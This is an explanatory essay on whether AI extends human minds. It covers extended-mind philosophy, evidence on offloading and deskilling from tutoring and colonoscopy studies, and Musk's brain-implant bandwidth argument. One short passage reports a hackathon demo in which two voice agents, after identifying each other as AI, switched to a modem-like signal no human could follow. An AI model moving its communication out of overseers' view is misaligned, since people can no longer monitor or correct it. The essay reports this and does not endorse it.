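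Whether something counts as midtended cognition depends on how fine-grained the exchange between person and AI is. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call it conversation when the two exchange whole sentences, paragraphs or finished products. Most current uses of a chatbot are of this kind, such as asking for an e-mail and getting one. Midtended cognition begins at about the level of single words, as when software completes a programmer's code while she types. At the finest level, person and AI would be joined at the nerve cells. A second scale measures how much the AI takes into account, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever written or read.

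On the first scale, much of the recent progress in AI has weakened the case for the external-brain thesis. An agent that works for a day and delivers a finished report exchanges larger units with its user than a chatbot does, and much larger ones than code completion does. The surveyor mixes her thinking with the AI's less when the AI can do more between messages.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo also explain why it is risky to judge a device by how natural it feels. Philosophers often take smooth, unthinking use as a sign that a tool has become part of someone, as with a blind person's cane. Pérez-Verdugo's counterexample is a smart tennis racket that adjusts the player's movements to improve her game. It might feel like part of her arm, but it anticipates her movements and alters the stroke in ways she doesn't fully notice. Smooth use of an ordinary racket suggests that the player alone is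 directing the stroke, but a smart racket also directs it, and she may not be able to tell its influence from her own.

The same problem affects their own definition, which relies on the person's sense of authorship. They acknowledge that people may adopt an AI's suggestions out of laziness or fear that their own work would be worse. A surveyor who accepts a sentence because she is tired may feel that she wrote it. Midtended cognition describes that experience well, but the feeling doesn't establish that the sentence came from her own skill.

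Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo do not regard the AI as a full partner either. They compare it to a system that designs road signs. A stop sign has a purpose only because people gave it one, and an AI that lays out new signs for a city would produce more signs with purposes without having purposes of its own. Whether or not that is right about today's agents, it matters less than it seems to for whether they extend a person's mind, because an agent that pursues a goal someone else gave it for six hours still works independently of the surveyor during those hours.

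In 2024 Chalmers gave a talk called "Does Generative AI Extend the Mind?" According to the programme, Aarhus University's *David Chalmers*, it would cover whether language models can extend the mind and under what circumstances. The conference report, Robophilosophy's *Keynote by David Chalmers*, quotes him as saying that as social AI systems become more like agents, "they will decreasingly extend the mind". This is close to the view of Hernández-Orallo and Vold. It is in slight tension with the 1998 paper, in which a spouse or a favourite waiter could hold some of a person's beliefs, since both are agents. The tension is only slight because Chalmers was describing a tendency and the waiter was an unusual case.

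### Who is part of whom

The question so far has been whether a device belongs to a person's mind, which puts the person at the centre. Clark defended that arrangement in a 2008 book. He argued that a human organism selects and looks after the props it thinks with, much as a spider spins and maintains its web. "Cognition is organism centered even when it is not organism bound", he wrote, and the organism, especially its brain, is "currently the most active element". "Currently" limits the claim to the devices of the time, and an AI agent can be far more active than its user.

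Smart (2018), in *Human-Extended Machine Cognition*, quotes these passages and argues that they are too centred on living things. If a machine can be part of a person's thinking, he sees no reason in principle why a person couldn't be part of a machine's. He imagines a computer system that performs some intelligent task, with a human doing one of the steps exactly as fast as the machinery would and with identical results. If a back-up processor had done that step, everyone would count the processor as part of the system, so Smart concludes that the human is part of it too.

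Smart's real example is Galaxy Zoo, a website where volunteers sort photographs of galaxies by shape. He argues that people who would call the sorting a cognitive process if software took it over should say the same about the original, because the task is the same. The original would then be a cognitive process that ran partly on software and partly on volunteers.

Two of Smart's three criteria are that the process is cognitive and that both people and machines carry it out. Both can be met whether the machine is extending the person or the person is extending the machine, so the third criterion is about control. The machine must do most of the work of setting up, monitoring and maintaining the process. Smart thinks this may be the most problematic criterion for his thesis, because people usually credit an achievement to the human involved.

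Smart counts the volunteers in this example as parts of the system because software could do the same job, which means the system could manage without them. His imaginary human also works at exactly the machine's speed, which real people rarely do. A person who counts as part of a system on this basis is in the position the slow-component argument describes.

Smart later tested the idea of machine-centred thinking on a working system, with the philosopher Robert Clowes and Clark himself. *ChatGPT, extended* (2025) describes their system, Digital Andy, a chatbot that answers questions about Clark's philosophy. They collected 58 of his publications, nearly a million words, and cut the text into passages. Software converted each passage into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, so that passages about similar things have similar numbers. When someone types a question, an app converts it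 in the same way and finds the passages with the most similar numbers, 20 of them if the passages are paragraphs. The app then sends these passages and the question to a language model. The model seems to be in Otto's position, with the database as its notebook, so the mind that might be extended is the machine's rather than the user's.

A test of 20 questions raised a first doubt about whether the model needed the database. On its usual settings and without the database, the model answered "Who is Otto?" with a remark about the name's Germanic origins. It identified him correctly with the database, but also without it when instructed to impersonate Clark, so it had probably absorbed some of Clark's work in training. Otto, by contrast, has no memory of the address. Smart and colleagues decided that the overlap between the model's training and the database was not a problem as long as the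 model actually used the passages. A person who could multiply 777 by 999 in her head can still extend her thinking with pen and paper. By the same reasoning, the surveyor's contact list could be part of her memory even if she knows some of the numbers by heart.

Smart and colleagues deny that Digital Andy is an extended system because of their second doubt. Otto opens his notebook because he wants to go to the museum. In Digital Andy, the app rather than the language model takes the question, searches the database, sends the passages to the model and collects the reply, so the model could just as well be described as part of the app's process. They note that this is the lead author's view and that the three of them disagree about how much the problem matters.

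They tested a model from 2023, and they point out that the objection does not apply to models that choose when to search or use other software. Today's agents do this routinely, and they can also consult people. Suppose that the surveyor's agent is halfway through its report and messages her to ask whether a boundary follows the hedge or the fence. She looks and answers, and the agent carries on. The agent has consulted her much as Otto consults his notebook. But she set the task and can stop it whenever she likes, so she controls the whole job even while she serves as a resource for one step in it. Smart's account allows for this, since he thinks that people can extend AI systems as well as be extended by them.

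Whether the AI extends the person or the person extends the AI is harder to say when the person is there because a rule requires it. Hernández-Orallo and Vold expect that where the law forbids a system to act alone, companies will have a reason to use people with AI extenders. A diagnosis program may make a doctor better at her job and be part of how she thinks. But if she signs whatever the program produces, she mainly supplies the signature. Hernández-Orallo and Vold warn that companies could get around a ban on autonomous systems by creating extended "zombies" of this kind, which on paper would look the same as doctors who think with the program.

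Schneider's Global Brain Argument places people at the edge of a much larger system. It begins with AI systems that far exceed people in some respects, even if they have serious weaknesses in others. One or more of these systems becomes integrated across the Internet and works with the leading apps and search engines, as Google's services might if they grew more intelligent and more closely connected. People join this global brain as nodes that both send information to the system and receive it, unlike a video feed, which only sends. They could join through an implant, but a handheld phone is enough. In a paper finished in January 2025, Schneider held that the necessary kind of AI already existed and that people were already becoming nodes. She was less sure that a single integrated system existed, but thought it likely within five to ten years.

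A person needs only a phone to become a node, and she can still be at the centre of her own thinking. When the surveyor looks up a client's number, the contact list may be working as part of her memory. The phone may also be sending her location to a company at that moment, making her one of the company's sensors.

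## What happens to abilities that people hand over

Even if the surveyor's contact list is part of her memory, she has forgotten the numbers in it and couldn't ring anyone without her phone. Forgetting telephone numbers hardly matters, but it would matter more if she forgot how to write a firm letter or tell where an old boundary runs, because clients pay her for those skills. According to the external-brain argument, people will gain new abilities, but the benefit is smaller if they lose old ones in the process.

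### Why people offload and what it can cost

People offload because thinking is tiring and they make mistakes. Calculators and satnavs help with both problems. Offloading can also free working memory, the small mental store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. But *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) warns that people don't necessarily use the effort they save to think harder about the rest of the task.

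Someone who hands work to a device gets the result but often misses effort that would have been useful. People learn and keep skills by practising, and they remember material better when they have had to work on it.

*Is AI making us stupid?* (2026), by the psychologists Cash, Kelly and colleagues, distinguishes between skills, basic cognitive abilities and knowledge. A skill is something a person has learned to do, such as arithmetic or flying an aeroplane. Basic abilities are general capacities that skills depend on, such as working memory and the ability to concentrate on one thing and ignore others. Knowledge is the information a person can retrieve from memory. For example, a surveyor uses a skill when she handles a difficult client, knowledge when she recalls property law, and a basic ability when she keeps the start of a sentence in mind while finishing it.

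Cash and colleagues expect that people who hand a task over entirely will fail to acquire the skill or gradually lose it. They are less worried about basic abilities such as working memory, which seem hard to improve or damage. People who do brain-training exercises generally get better at those exercises and little else. If practice barely improves working memory, going without it may do little harm. This argument is indirect, and Cash and colleagues mention schooling as a possible exception, because it is associated with modest changes in basic abilities. Schooling starts in childhood and lasts for years, as AI use now may, and language models are too new for anyone to know the effects of using them for that long.

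Older devices have a fairly reassuring record. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' skills. But students using a calculator still have to decide what to calculate, a decision they can hand over to a chatbot. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found a decline in retained mathematical knowledge with generative AI that had not appeared with calculators or search engines, and attributes the decline to this difference. It borrows Shaw and Nave's term "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny.

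Cognitive surrender looks a lot like automatic endorsement, so the habit that brings someone closer to having an extended mind probably also means she learns less.

### From search engines to AI summaries

The best-known early research on this subject was a 2011 study of search engines by Betsy Sparrow and colleagues, which reported what became known as the Google effect. *The extended hollowed mind* (Klein and Klein, 2025) summarises the effect as people remembering less of the information they expect to be able to look up, and more about where to find it.

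The study's replication record is mixed. A project published in 2018 repeated 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and failed to reproduce Sparrow's finding that hard questions make people think of computers. Sparrow tested memory for stored facts in separate experiments. On memory, Cash and colleagues cite considerable later evidence that people are less likely to recall information if they could store it on a computer while learning it, partly because they make less effort. People don't memorise the shopping lists they write either, so this is less alarming than the name "Google effect" suggests.

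By 2025 researchers were treating web search as the more demanding alternative to chatbots. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants. In the first, 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to learn how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for an imagined friend. The ChatGPT users spent less time learning and said they had learned fewer new things. Their advice was shorter and more alike, and they felt less ownership of it.

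The two groups might have read different facts, so in the second experiment Melumad and Yun gave 1,979 people the same information, either as a set of linked websites or as a summary in the style of ChatGPT. In the third, both groups used Google, but one saw ordinary links and the other saw Google's AI summary. The pattern held across the experiments, so the cause seems to be that people who read a summary don't have to compare sources and combine them themselves.

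These experiments are better evidence about effort than about lasting knowledge. Advice to an imaginary friend is an indirect measure of what someone knows, and Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, points out that the participants' pay didn't depend on how good their advice was. The ChatGPT users also spent less time, so they may have learned just as much per minute, and someone who only needs to plant one row of beans may reasonably prefer the summary.

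### Students with an AI and without it

A stricter test is to let people practise with AI and then take it away. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test with nearly a thousand school students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023 and covered about fifty classes, each with four 90-minute mathematics sessions.

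KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reported on an experiment with three groups of students. One group practised with an ordinary chat interface to the language model GPT-4, which would solve a problem if asked. Another used a tutor version of the same model, which was instructed to give hints and hold back the answer. The third had no AI. On the practice problems, the students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those with no AI, and the students with the tutor version scored 127 per cent higher. Everyone then took a test without AI. The students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI, and the students who had used the tutor version did no better than those who had practised without AI.

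The tutor version more than doubled students' scores during practice and prevented nearly all the harm, but the students showed no extra gain afterwards. How well someone performs with an AI is therefore a poor guide to what she will be able to do without it. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) cites a review of research on programming students that similarly found AI helped them finish faster and score higher but gave them no significant advantage in learning.

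The Turkish trial was randomised and large, but it covered one subject at one school over a few sessions, with a model that is now old. It also measured how well students learned something new, so it doesn't show what happens to skills people already have.

Other results are more favourable to AI. *The calculator analogy* reports that four large reviews published in 2025 found mostly positive effects of language models on achievement and knowledge. But Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) object in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* that many existing studies last only hours or weeks, and that some test students while they still have the AI. The Turkish students would have seemed very successful if they had been tested that way.

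### Tutoring trials with opposite results

The results of several larger trials came out in 2026, and they conflict. They are measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely students' scores are spread. An improvement of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to ahead of about 60 per cent of it.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on a trial with 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. Teachers used a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. Google DeepMind equated the resulting gain with more than a year of typical progress (Ghahramani, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, 2026). Google was testing its own product, though it had registered the trial's design in advance.

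In a trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at a large American university, Liu, Sweet and colleagues found the reverse (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, 2026). When they compared sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Students whose parents had not been to university seemed to lose more. Across all the courses, the estimated loss was 0.29 standard deviations, which was statistically significant only by a looser standard than researchers normally use. The results are also less certain because grades depend partly on the instructor, and the trial had only 30.

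Students with the tutor also participated less in the course's online system, by 0.90 standard deviations. Some of that drop may be because they asked the tutor their questions instead. But their grades also fell, so Liu and colleagues suspect that the tutor replaced work that had been teaching them something. In Sierra Leone, by contrast, a teacher was in the room and had planned the lesson around the AI. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a similar split between two studies by one researcher. One AI tutor seemed to help struggling middle-school students with mathematics, while another hurt university students' grades.

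The largest of these trials supports the idea that the teacher's role matters. Li and colleagues, whose team included two of the researchers from the Turkish trial, studied 7,200 students at 19 universities over three semesters. They helped instructors design their own AI tools instead of supplying a tutor. Some built simulated clients for students to interview, and others built coaches that asked questions. Most instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they could see an answer. This wasn't always easy to enforce, and one instructor complained of rewriting the instructions several times while the AI "kept giving out details".

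These students gained 0.26 standard deviations on exams without AI when Li and colleagues compared whole classes, and 0.32 when they compared individual students. The estimate for classes is imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.02 to 0.51. Li and colleagues say they can't tell which tools worked. The trial also doesn't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of an instructor rethinking a course with technical help, which might have improved the course even without AI.

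Withholding answers does not seem to be enough. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khanmigo, an AI tutor that coaches students through Khan Academy exercises, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Mathematics scores rose by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as when students use Khan Academy without the AI. Yet AI can teach students who spend time working with it. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned people preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and found equivalent gains from the AI and the human. The effect of AI on learning seems to depend less on how capable the model is than on whether students still do the work.

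### When experts get used to help

The surveyor finished her training years ago, so she is more like an experienced doctor than a student. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked at 19 Polish doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. They averaged 27.6 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 of these examinations. At the end of 2021, their four clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. As part of a larger trial, the clinics used the system on some days and not on others.

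Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the system arrived with those in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648). Cash and colleagues treat this as evidence that a skill may have decayed.

But nobody had randomly assigned patients to the earlier or the later period, and the clinics' work changed a lot in between. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its national screening programme, and the clinics used the freed capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. The patients in the later period were different, and doctors with nearly twice as many examinations to do may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for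 age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when doctors do much of their looking. The clinic with the highest initial rate had the largest fall, and part of that fall may have been the end of an unusually good period.

Even if AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. By the same reasoning, the doctors are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. The researchers suggest that the doctors became less focused and felt less responsible, and cite an experiment in which doctors reading breast scans detected less when they expected help from AI. A lapse in attention might be easier to reverse than a lost skill, though either has the same consequences for a patient whose adenoma is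 missed. Other specialists are more optimistic. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, commenting on a study by Okumura and colleagues, found "a reassuring signal" about the same kind of AI.

### Whether a lost skill is a loss

Defenders of the external brain can accept most of these findings and deny that they matter. Surveyors once did their calculations with printed tables of logarithms, and nobody thinks less of a modern surveyor who can't use them. If someone writes better letters with an AI assistant than she ever wrote alone, and the assistant is always available, defenders would say she has lost nothing she needs. They would consider testing her without AI as unfair as quizzing Otto without his notebook.

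The reply assumes that person and device together do better than the person did before. The fair comparison is therefore with what people could do before they began to rely on the device. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before the AI arrived. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3 per cent with its help and 22.4 per cent without it. Comparing only the two later figures suggests a benefit that the earlier figure puts in doubt. The difference between 28.4 and 25.3 could be chance, and the change in patients affects this comparison too. Still, Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility that randomised trials exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the unaided doctors in them may already have got used to having it.

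The reply also depends on the device being available. The Polish clinics in effect scheduled an outage every few days, and if the decline was real, the patients who came on those days received worse care. For the surveyor, an outage is only a nuisance, because her letter can wait until the afternoon. She could also keep a second assistant from another company, or a smaller model that runs on her own computer. Where a task can't wait, people could regularly practise without the AI. Cash and colleagues list as open questions whether such refresher training would maintain a skill and how often people would need it.

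A price rise is harder to prepare for. The surveyor can refuse to pay double for the assistant if she can still write her own letters. Otherwise, she has to pay or find another assistant. Competition protects her as long as there are several good assistants and she can take her saved files with her. She relies on her electricity supplier in a similar way, but the assistant also provides part of her professional competence.

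The need to judge what the device produces is a more serious problem for the reply, because it can arise even when the device is working well. Hamsa Bastani, one of the researchers in the Turkish trial, told Knowledge at Wharton that people who use AI as a crutch may never build the skills they need to use it effectively. Klein and Klein describe how a person who doesn't know the subject may half notice that an answer is odd but be unable to work out what is wrong with it. Suppose the agent's report puts a boundary along a hedge. The surveyor knows from years of fieldwork that farmers replant hedges, so she looks for an older map, but a trainee who has always had an agent may see no reason to look for one.

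People may also stop checking before they lose the ability to check. Margondai and colleagues cite a survey in which 319 office and professional workers described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. That may have been sensible if their confidence was justified, but the survey can't show whether it was.

Checking work doesn't always take the same skill as doing it. Anyone who can multiply can check a square root, and people who can't cook can tell when soup is too salty. A more reliable AI also needs less checking. But this is awkward for the external-brain thesis, because a surveyor who no longer needs to judge her AI agent's report has lost one of her main reasons for being involved. Her share in the work may shrink to saying what she wants and signing at the end, even if the work is as good as before or better.

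### What people would still bring to a partnership

Licklider's symbiosis depended on each side doing what it was good at. The studies so far don't show that AI must end this division of work. They found losses in particular skills and kinds of knowledge, mostly where the AI did the whole task, but none showed that people's basic abilities had declined. When a teacher set up the work so that students still had to think, students often learned as much as before or more.

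But the arrangements that protected learning all made the AI less convenient, because it gave a hint when the student wanted the answer or required an attempt first. A school can insist on this because students are there to learn. The surveyor's employer wants the letter sent, and her client doesn't care whether she learned anything by writing it. Kurzweil's ideal, in which thoughts simply appear, would remove even more of the effort. If people learn through effort, a closer link to AI could make them more capable while it is connected but leave them with less of their own to contribute.

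This is likely to affect beginners most. Klein and Klein argue that AI raises novices towards an average standard and amplifies the abilities of experts, who know enough to direct it and notice its mistakes. The surveyor can be a partner to her agent because she spent years doing the work it now does. Her trainee would need some of those years too, and the firm would have to pay him to do work that the agent could do much faster.

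## Whether a direct link to the brain would keep humans level with AI

Even a surveyor who has kept all her skills has to type what she knows into the AI with her thumbs, which is slow. Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, thinks this slowness is the main obstacle to a lasting partnership between people and AI. He proposes a brain-computer interface with enough bandwidth to make the AI feel like part of the person using it.

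### A third layer of the mind

The fullest account of Musk's reasoning is Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, which the blogger Tim Urban wrote in 2017 after interviewing him. Musk argues that typing on a phone is so slow that a person can only be weakly integrated with an AI, and that the AI will "go by itself, because it's too slow to talk to". The aims of such a separate AI may conflict with ours. With a fast enough link, he argues, the AI would not be "other". Otherwise he expects people to end up useless or, in what he called a good outcome, as something like house cats.

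A hackathon demonstration from early 2025 gives some idea of what he fears. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes how two voice agents chatted in English until each confirmed that the other was an AI, then switched to a modem-like noise that no human listener could follow.

Musk pictures the mind in layers. The limbic system, deep in the brain, supplies drives such as hunger and fear, and the cortex on the outside does the planning. An AI reached through an implant would be a third layer. Nobody says "my limbic system is hungry", and Urban writes that someone whose AI solved a problem would likewise say that she had solved it. Musk told him, "It's not some thing that you offload to, it's you." Urban admits that he could grasp this only for moments at a time before he went back to imagining an outside system that he was communicating with.

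Musk adds to the external-brain argument the premise that bandwidth decides whether an AI is part of someone or only a tool she uses. Clark and Chalmers would reject this premise as it stands, since they argued that Lucy still has her beliefs even though her biological memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain. It is also unclear why a fast connection would make an AI loyal. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* (2024), Musk points out that the cortex is much cleverer than the limbic system yet works largely to keep it happy, and suggests that a benign AI might do the same for people. But the cortex serves the limbic system because the two evolved together in one body and neither can survive without the other, not because the connection between them is fast. An AI in a data centre would keep running without its person. niplav also calls the comparison leaky, because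 the relationship between the two parts of the brain is unlike that between a person and a more intelligent system with different goals.

A wide link would therefore not be enough by itself, though it might still be necessary. Whether anyone can build one depends on what causes the slowness.

### Counting bits

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Ten bits can pick out one possibility from about a thousand (2 multiplied by itself ten times). Multiplying the number of symbols a person produces per second by the number of bits in each gives an estimate of how fast she communicates.

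Suppose the surveyor types 40 words a minute. Counting spaces, that is about 240 characters a minute, or four a second. If she hit 27 keys at random, each character would carry nearly five bits. But readers of English can often guess the next letter, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that each one adds only about one bit. The surveyor therefore types at about four bits a second.

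Musk's own figure is lower. He told Lex Fridman that a person communicates at less than one bit per second, averaged over a day, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody produces 86,400 tokens in a day. He was counting each token (a word or piece of a word that a language model handles as a unit) as one bit. Shannon estimated that a five-letter word carries about five bits, so someone would have to produce roughly 17,000 words a day to average one bit per second. Many people produce fewer, so Musk's conclusion may be right for them even though his arithmetic is loose.

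The average isn't very informative, however, because it includes the hours when she is asleep or has nothing to say. Musk's argument depends on how fast she can communicate when she is trying to tell the AI something. He compares that rate with that of an AI communicating at terabits per second, for which talking to a person would be "like talking to a tree".

### Ten bits a second

An advanced typist copying a manuscript types 120 words a minute, which Zheng and Meister (2024) equate to ten keystrokes, or ten bits, a second in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. They reviewed nearly a century of measurements and found that other human behaviour runs at a similar pace. Meister told The Transmitter that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which is equivalent to ten bits. A presenter speaking at 160 words a minute conveys about 13 bits a second.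 Zheng had expected competitive video gamers to be faster because their fingers move so quickly, Zimmer (2024) reported in *The New York Times*. But gamers have fewer keys to choose from than typists, and their rate was also ten bits a second.

The obvious explanation for the limit could be how fast people move their fingers and mouths, so Zheng and Meister looked at feats in which people take in information first and move later. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. One record holder studied his cube for about 5.5 seconds. It takes about 65 bits to specify one arrangement of the cube, so he was taking in 11.8 bits a second. Competitors tend to spend about as long studying the cube as turning it, which would be odd if hand speed were the main limit. The record for memorising a shuffled pack of cards works out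 at nearly 18 bits a second, and the record for a long string of ones and zeros at about five.

The senses are far faster. An eye has about six million cones, the cells that detect colour, and each can transmit about 270 bits a second, so one eye takes in about 1.6 billion bits a second, compared with the typist's ten. Zheng and Meister describe this gap, a factor of about 100 million, as perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science.

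Ten bits a second is a rounded figure, and some of their own entries are well above it. They list reading at 28 to 45 bits a second and speech at 39, the latter from a study of 17 languages that estimated the predictability of speech differently. Xie and Alanwar consider estimates of this kind accurate to about a factor of ten. That is accurate enough to judge Musk's hopes, because he said in 2024 that implants might reach a megabit per second within five years, which is 100,000 times ten bits a second and 20,000 times fifty.

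The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei raised a more serious objection with Zimmer. Zheng and Meister leave out the signals people use unconsciously to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and including them would give a vastly higher rate. But Sauerbrei found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories, which are what matter when the surveyor communicates with her assistant.

### Whether the limit is inside the head

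An implant that bypasses the surveyor's thumbs will let her communicate faster if her thumbs are the bottleneck. But if she forms decisions at about ten bits a second, the implant will still transmit them at about that rate, even with a million times the bandwidth.

There is good evidence that the brain itself limits how fast people can think. People given two tasks at once have to deal with one before starting the other, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. A guest at a noisy party can follow one conversation but not several. In Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, Meister said that Musk could not communicate with a computer through an implant any faster than he could by telephone. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, thinks the limit may be one that "no amount of neural engineering" can overcome.

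Most people feel that far more is going on in their heads than they can express. Zheng and Meister call this "the Musk illusion". A person could do or think any one of about a thousand things in the next second, so all of them seem to be there at once, but she can only do or think them one at a time.

However, nobody knows what causes the limit. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about ten bits a second, about as much as the whole person does, and the brain has billions of them. One suggestion is that nervous systems evolved to steer an animal towards food, and an animal can only go in one direction at a time. Without a known cause, it is hard to be sure the limit is fixed. Jiang (2026) adds in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that all existing measurements come from people acting through an ordinary body, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans that never reaches the muscles.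 Jiang considers the size of any such stream an open question.

The brain prepares words that a person never says and actions that she cancels, and a sensitive enough implant might detect all of them. Suppose a surveyor composes three replies to a rude client in her head. Recording all three would produce three times as much text, but she would still have to decide which one to send. Jiang argues that a decoded brain state becomes communication only when the person selects it and confirms that it is what she means. As implants improve, the speed of communication depends more on how quickly she can choose and confirm, and less on the hardware. Jiang expects large gains at first, mostly from bypassing damaged nerves and slow muscles, and much smaller ones later.

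A slow channel can also do more than its bit rate suggests. If the surveyor reads a draft letter and types "be firmer", she has sent about ten bits, and the assistant rewrites the whole page. This works because the assistant already has the letter, the history of the unpaid bill and a general idea of what firmness means. Xie and Alanwar compare a word to an index entry, which can be short because the listener already has the content it points to. Musk made a similar point to Fridman about memes. He also conceded that having to compress a thought may help people find what is essential in it, and that a faster link would probably make them more verbose. Giving the assistant more knowledge of its user may therefore be an easier way to improve communication than surgery to increase bandwidth.

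### How implants read and why writing is harder

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses, and an electrode close enough to a neuron can detect them. Ashlee Vance's cover story in LIFE magazine describes how Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down, received Neuralink's first implant in January 2024. A surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the area that controls movement. A coin-sized device sends the signals wirelessly to a computer.

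Software then has to learn what the signals mean. The patient tries to make a movement set in advance, such as pushing a cursor towards a target on the left, while the software records which neurons are active. With enough examples, it can infer the intended movement from the activity alone. A speech implant does the same with the movements of attempted speech, and a language model can help choose between words that produce similar brain signals.

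*The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* offers a good reply to Zheng and Meister, though its author, Angle, writes for Paradromics, which builds implants with many electrodes and so has an obvious interest in the debate. He accepts their low rate for the sake of argument, and even calculates that a 1989 Game Boy could display the decisions of more than 27,000 people. But he points out that a device may need to record a huge amount of data to find a few bits. A speed camera, for example, takes a detailed photograph to read a number plate, which would be unreadable in an eight-pixel picture.

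Angle also argues that people want more from their bodies than the ability to issue commands. Zheng and Meister suggest that most paralysed people could direct a robot by voice, such as by telling it to bring a beer to their lips. Angle replies that many would rather lift the glass themselves. He imagines a fairground game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a cat appears on a screen and into the right hoop when a dog does. Each choice of hoop conveys only one bit, but a player who said "left" or "right" while a robot threw the ball would miss most of the fun.

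Angle defends high bandwidth because it allows accurate decoding and rich experience. These are strong reasons to give patients better implants, but they don't support Musk's argument. An implant with a million electrodes could be worth having for both reasons without helping its owner make decisions any faster.

Writing to the brain is harder than reading from it. When the surveyor wants to move a cursor, her brain forms the intention and the software only has to recognise it. If the software gets it wrong, she sees the cursor move the wrong way and corrects it. To put something into her brain, a device has to create the right pattern of activity among her neurons, which are arranged differently from anyone else's.

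Implants can produce simple sensations. Cochlear implants send sound to the auditory nerve, and Jiang cites an experiment in which stimulating the cortex to produce a sense of touch helped someone control a robotic arm. Vision has proved more difficult. Zheng and Meister reported in 2024 that, after decades of work, every patient with the retinal implants they reviewed was still legally blind, and the main companies behind the implants had gone out of business.

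Jiang argues that copying a pianist's ability into someone else's brain would require a pattern of activity suited to the recipient's hands, muscles and sense of touch, which differ from the pianist's. Stimulation might help a learner improve faster, but she would still have to practise. Jiang doesn't discuss factual knowledge, but Urban and the technologist Ramez Naam worked out four levels of access to the Internet through an implant. At the first level, the answer to a question appears as text in the mind's eye. At the second, the person simply knows the answer a second later. At the third, she knows it so smoothly that she can't tell whether it came from her own memory. At the fourth, she could download *Moby-Dick* and have opinions about its themes. Naam thought that all four were possible but that the last would take a very long time, if it ever came.

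At the lowest level, the link would act like a screen inside the head. Only the higher levels would give the surveyor much that her phone doesn't, and they all require writing knowledge into the brain in a form it can use.

### What patients can do in late 2026

The most impressive results so far are in speech. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, gave an implant to Casey Harrell, who has ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Harrell, who works full time, has used the implant for two years without needing researchers present and has produced two million words, at 56 words a minute. The 99% figure comes from controlled tests.

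Harrell's speed is about five bits a second, close to the average typist's, which was 51 words a minute in the Finnish study Zimmer cites. His two million words over two years come to about 2,700 a day. Averaged over all 24 hours, as Musk does, that is less than a fifth of a bit per second, though Harrell evidently does a great deal with those words.

Arbaugh uses his implant to move a cursor, so he can browse the web, send messages and play chess and video games. Musk told Fridman that Arbaugh had doubled the world record for this kind of control with only 10 to 15 per cent of his electrodes working. The implant replaces a mouse, and when Arbaugh uses a chatbot, he uses the same one as everybody else. Vance's statement that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain" is therefore misleading.

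*Neuralink ALS Trial Opens to Test Brain Implant Control* (John-Anyaehie, 2026) reported on 1 December that enrolment was open for a study of whether Neuralink's brain implant helps people with severe paralysis use computers.

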